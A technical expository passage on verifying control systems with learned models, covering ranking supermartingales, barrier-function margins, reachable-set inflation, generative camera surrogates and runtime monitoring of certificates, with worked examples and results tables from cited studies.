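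### How much error a ranking function tolerates

Other certificates prove that a run eventually reaches a target, not that it stays safe. A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function V of the state whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step outside the target. Because V cannot fall below zero, the run reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V(s₀)/ε steps on average. If the target is the set of states where the run is decided, the certificate bounds the expected number of steps until a decision, which the earlier bounds needed.

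Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study when such a certificate carries over from a learned model to the true MDP under a fixed policy. They define the total probability error η as the sum of |P − P̄| over all states, actions and next states. If V is at most B and falls by at least ε′ on the model, it falls by at least

ε′ − Bη

in the true MDP. With B = 50 and a slack of 1, the proof survives if η is below 0.02.

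This requirement is strict because η sums the errors across the entire model. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the average error per state and action would have to be below 0.000005. But the proof uses only one state and one action at a time, so a total variation error below 0.02 in each state under the policy would also be enough.

Engineers have to choose η before they collect the data, but B and the slack come from a certificate that they can compute only afterwards. Akshay and colleagues resolve the condition's apparent circularity by fixing both B and the slack in advance. Their certificate is the expected number of steps to the target in the learned model, which falls by exactly 1 per step, so the slack is always 1.

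The bound on B assumes a known minimum p_min for every nonzero transition probability. If the target is at most D transitions away from any state, a run reaches it within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. The expected time to reach it is therefore at most D / p_min^D. This limit applies to the true MDP, but B is for the learned one, which may underestimate a transition's probability. If η is at most p_min/2, every real transition has probability at least p_min/2 in the learned MDP. So B is at most D / (p_min/2)^D, and any η below (p_min/2)^D / D is small enough.

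For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, η must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. D is also unknown to the learner, which can only use the bound that D is less than the number of states. For 20 states, the limit falls to about 10⁻²⁶.

An assumption like this is necessary if the sample size must be fixed in advance. Akshay and colleagues prove this with an example in which the system moves from one state to the target with a tiny probability and otherwise stays put. Until the learner observes the move, the data look the same as if the target were unreachable. If the probability is one in a million, the learner needs about 3 million samples to have a 95 percent chance of observing the move, and this sample size can't be calculated from the number of states and actions alone.

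In practice, engineers could learn a model, compute B on it and check whether a confidence bound on η is below 1/B. If it is not, they collect more data. The transfer theorem does not need p_min for this check, but without p_min they cannot know in advance how long the process will take.

The check may also reject certificates that work. In seven small test problems, the experimenters computed the certificate on one model and then changed the probabilities to create the "true" model. The table shows five of these problems.

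| Test problem | η | B | Guaranteed decrease, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, progress probability 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Cycle, progress probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.3 | 0.50 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −106 | 0.96 |

The certificate remained valid in all seven problems, although the theorem guaranteed this in only four. The experimenters chose the changes themselves, so a different error of the same size might still invalidate a certificate.

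Much of the looseness comes from B, the largest value of V anywhere, because a single step usually leads only to states with similar values. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 units forward or, with probability 0.25, the same distance back. With V as the remaining distance, the expected decrease is 0.005. If V never exceeds 10, the general rule tolerates a total variation error of 0.0005. But the two possible next values differ by only 0.02, so the probability of moving back could rise by almost 0.25 before the expected decrease disappears. Using this smaller range requires knowing that the real robot never moves more than 0.01 units in one step.

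If the slip probability rises above 0.5 on a short stretch, V is no longer a valid certificate. Unless the robot is certain to slip somewhere, it still reaches the target with probability 1, but it takes far longer. An invalid certificate therefore does not mean that the property is false.

### The margin of a barrier function

Robot controllers often use a certificate without probabilities. A barrier function h is positive inside a region and negative outside it, and the controller limits how fast h may fall. On the model, the condition is

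rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where the decay rate α is a positive number. The robot may approach the edge of the region quickly while it is far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer. At h = 0 the function can no longer fall, so a run that starts inside the region stays there.

Now suppose the real system's abstract state moves with a velocity that differs from the model's by at most e. If the gradient of h has a length of at most K, this error changes the rate of h by at most Ke, so in the real system

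rate of change of h ≥ −αh − Ke.

At h = 0 the function can now keep falling until the right-hand side is zero, at h = −Ke/α. The margin is therefore the gradient bound K times the model error e, divided by the decay rate α.

Lutkus and colleagues prove this result for latent models, and show that the same margin holds for systems that move in discrete steps. Real runs cannot leave the set {h ≥ −Ke/α}, which is larger than the set {h ≥ 0} certified on the model. A robot that starts in the certified set may enter the strip around it, so unsafe states must lie outside the larger set.

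In one example from Lutkus and colleagues, a controlled car has to stay at least 4.5 units from another car. The barrier function is the distance minus a chosen limit, so K = 1. Unmodelled forces change the velocity by at most 1 unit per second, and α is 2, which gives a margin of 0.5, so the controller uses a limit of 5. In the simulation, the cars kept the required distance even though the disturbance always pushed them towards each other. Lutkus and colleagues designed this abstraction by hand and assumed the error bound, so the example tests the margin but not a learned model.

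Mootz and colleagues point out that if the limit is moved, the barrier condition has to be checked again at the new edge, where the controller may not be strong enough to meet it. One can also keep the original limit and require the model's rate under each action to be at least −αh + Ke. The real rate is then at least −αh, so the certified set itself is safe. This version works as a shield for any policy, provided e bounds the error for every permitted action.

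This margin stays the same however long the system runs, whereas the bounds for long runs in earlier sections grow with time. With an error of 1 millimetre per step, K = 1 and a decay rate of 0.1 per step, the margin is 1 centimetre after 100 steps and after a million. The controller keeps correcting the deviation, much as contracting dynamics would.

A larger α shrinks the margin but requires more of the controller. In the two-car example, the motor speed that the proof requires grows with α. In the cartpole experiments of Mootz and colleagues, few encoders had a region classed as safe at the slowest setting of α, but at α = 8, all 30 encoders trained to preserve the cart's position had one. No value of α would help an encoder that discards information about a danger that grows without limit.

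### Inflating the reachable set

Engineers can also compute every state the model can reach at each step from a given set of starting states. If the real run always stays within a distance Δ of the model run from the same start, then enlarging each of these sets by Δ in every direction ensures that they contain every real run. The system is therefore safe if the enlarged sets contain no unsafe state.

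The certificate then depends on Δ. Amplifying and summing the largest one-step error over time gives a Δ that holds for every starting state but may grow quickly. Sampling whole runs usually gives a much smaller Δ. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) simulate pairs of runs from neighbouring states under the same controls and record the largest distance between them at each time. For a single time step, about 1,600 pairs are enough to conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of new pairs would exceed the recorded distance. Covering 21 time steps at once takes about 5,600 pairs.

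That 1 percent applies to pairs drawn in the same way as the sample, so the exceptions may all lie in one dangerous region. Both runs also use the same dynamics, so the result extends a check from tested states to their neighbours but does not measure how much the simulator differs from the real system.

### Replacing the camera with a network

Many controllers choose their actions from camera images. Computing reachable sets for them requires knowing which images a given set of positions can produce, and no formula describes that. Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with a generative network that generates an image for each physical state. Earlier surrogates also take random inputs, which have no physical meaning but make the images more varied. Verification has to cover every value of these inputs within some range, which makes the set of possible images very large.

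In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the random inputs. Their network computes a single 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image from the physical state alone. They train it on 10,000 state-image pairs with two losses. The first penalises pixel differences between the real and generated images, with extra weight on important parts of the picture. The second penalises differences between the actions the controller takes when it sees each image.

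The verifier starts with a small box of states and computes a set that contains all the images the network could generate for them. It passes this set through the controller to get the possible actions, then uses the equations of motion to get the possible next states. It repeats this for every step.

In a revised version of the study, Geng and colleagues compare their network with a generative surrogate on four simulated tasks, using the same starting boxes and the same verifier. Their network produced sets of reachable states that were 2 to 637 times smaller, and intervals for how well a run meets its specification that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But in a braking task with four uncertain variables, the method left about 56 percent of the starting region undecided after 800 seconds. Bounding the images and the controller's reaction to them caused, on average, 67 to 78 percent of the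 excess size of the reachable sets, depending on the task.

All these results concern a closed loop in which the network replaces the camera. The revised version states that its certificates do not cover the real system and leaves extending them to it for future work.

An earlier version did include such a step. For a sample of starting states, the experimenters ran the controller once with real images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs over 20 steps. They then used conformal prediction, which sorts the recorded distances and picks one large enough that the distance for a new pair of runs will stay below it with probability at least 95 percent. They enlarged the reachable set by that distance. The table shows the resulting bounds and the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could certify with the new network.

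| Task | Bound for the generative surrogate | Bound for the new network | Certified for the surrogate loop | Certified after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

CartPole loses the most because the pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright, and the inflation takes up 0.093 radians of that on each side. The recorded distance sums the deviations of all state variables, so it probably overstates the error in the angle.

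The resulting guarantee is weaker than a proof for each cell because it covers only a random start from the same distribution as the sample. If that sample comes from the whole CartPole region, which the experimenters divided into 3,600 cells, the 5 percent of exceptions could fill 180 cells. A failure rate of 5 percent is also too high for a shield with a threshold of 0.02. The specifications concerned only the state at the last step, so the experimenters enlarged only the set of states at that step, but "never fall" would require enlarging the set at every step. Finally, a simulator drew the "real" camera images, with no changes in lighting or background.

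### Largest errors and average errors

The barrier margin and the reachable sets both depend on the model's largest error, but training reduces its average error. In the two-car example, suppose the model is exact except during one second out of 100, when its error is 1. The average error is 0.01, which would give a margin of 0.005. But during that second, h can fall from 0 to −0.43, a drop 86 times as large as that margin.

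Lutkus and colleagues faced this problem in a cartpole experiment with a learned latent model. They trained the model on averaged losses, then searched a grid of states for the largest error, which was 0.0183. From this they calculated that a function measuring the distance from balance would settle below 3.13. Applying the errors directly instead of multiplying two worst cases lowered the bound to 1.93, and the simulated runs settled far below that. They note that this is not a rigorous verification, because the error may be larger between grid points.

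A barrier function reduces the region that engineers have to test. Runs cannot leave the enlarged set, so the error bound only has to hold there and just beyond its edge. The global loss would also require testing states that the controller never lets the system reach.

Supermartingales are more forgiving, because their condition already concerns an average over random outcomes. Suppose the certificate fails in some states, where the expected value of V rises by an amount r(s). For a fixed policy,

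violation probability ≤ V(s₀) + expected sum of r(s) along a real run.

Like the coupling bound for a fixed policy, this weights each error by how often the policy encounters it, so it has the same limitation for shields.

### Testing the certificate during operation

A certificate may also stop being valid after deployment, for example because a surface becomes slippery. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore test the one-step condition while the system runs. In a random system, V can sometimes rise even when the condition holds, so their monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. As long as the condition holds, the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that it cannot grow in expectation, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore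 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent, however long the system runs.

For the robot that slips with probability 0.25, the largest permitted bet multiplies the wealth by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a step forward. Six slips in a row trigger the alarm. If the slip probability rose to 0.45 everywhere, the alarm would typically come after about 30 steps.

The limit on false alarms does not limit how often the monitor misses a real error. If the first large error occurs next to the drop, the robot may fall before the monitor has collected enough evidence to raise an alarm.
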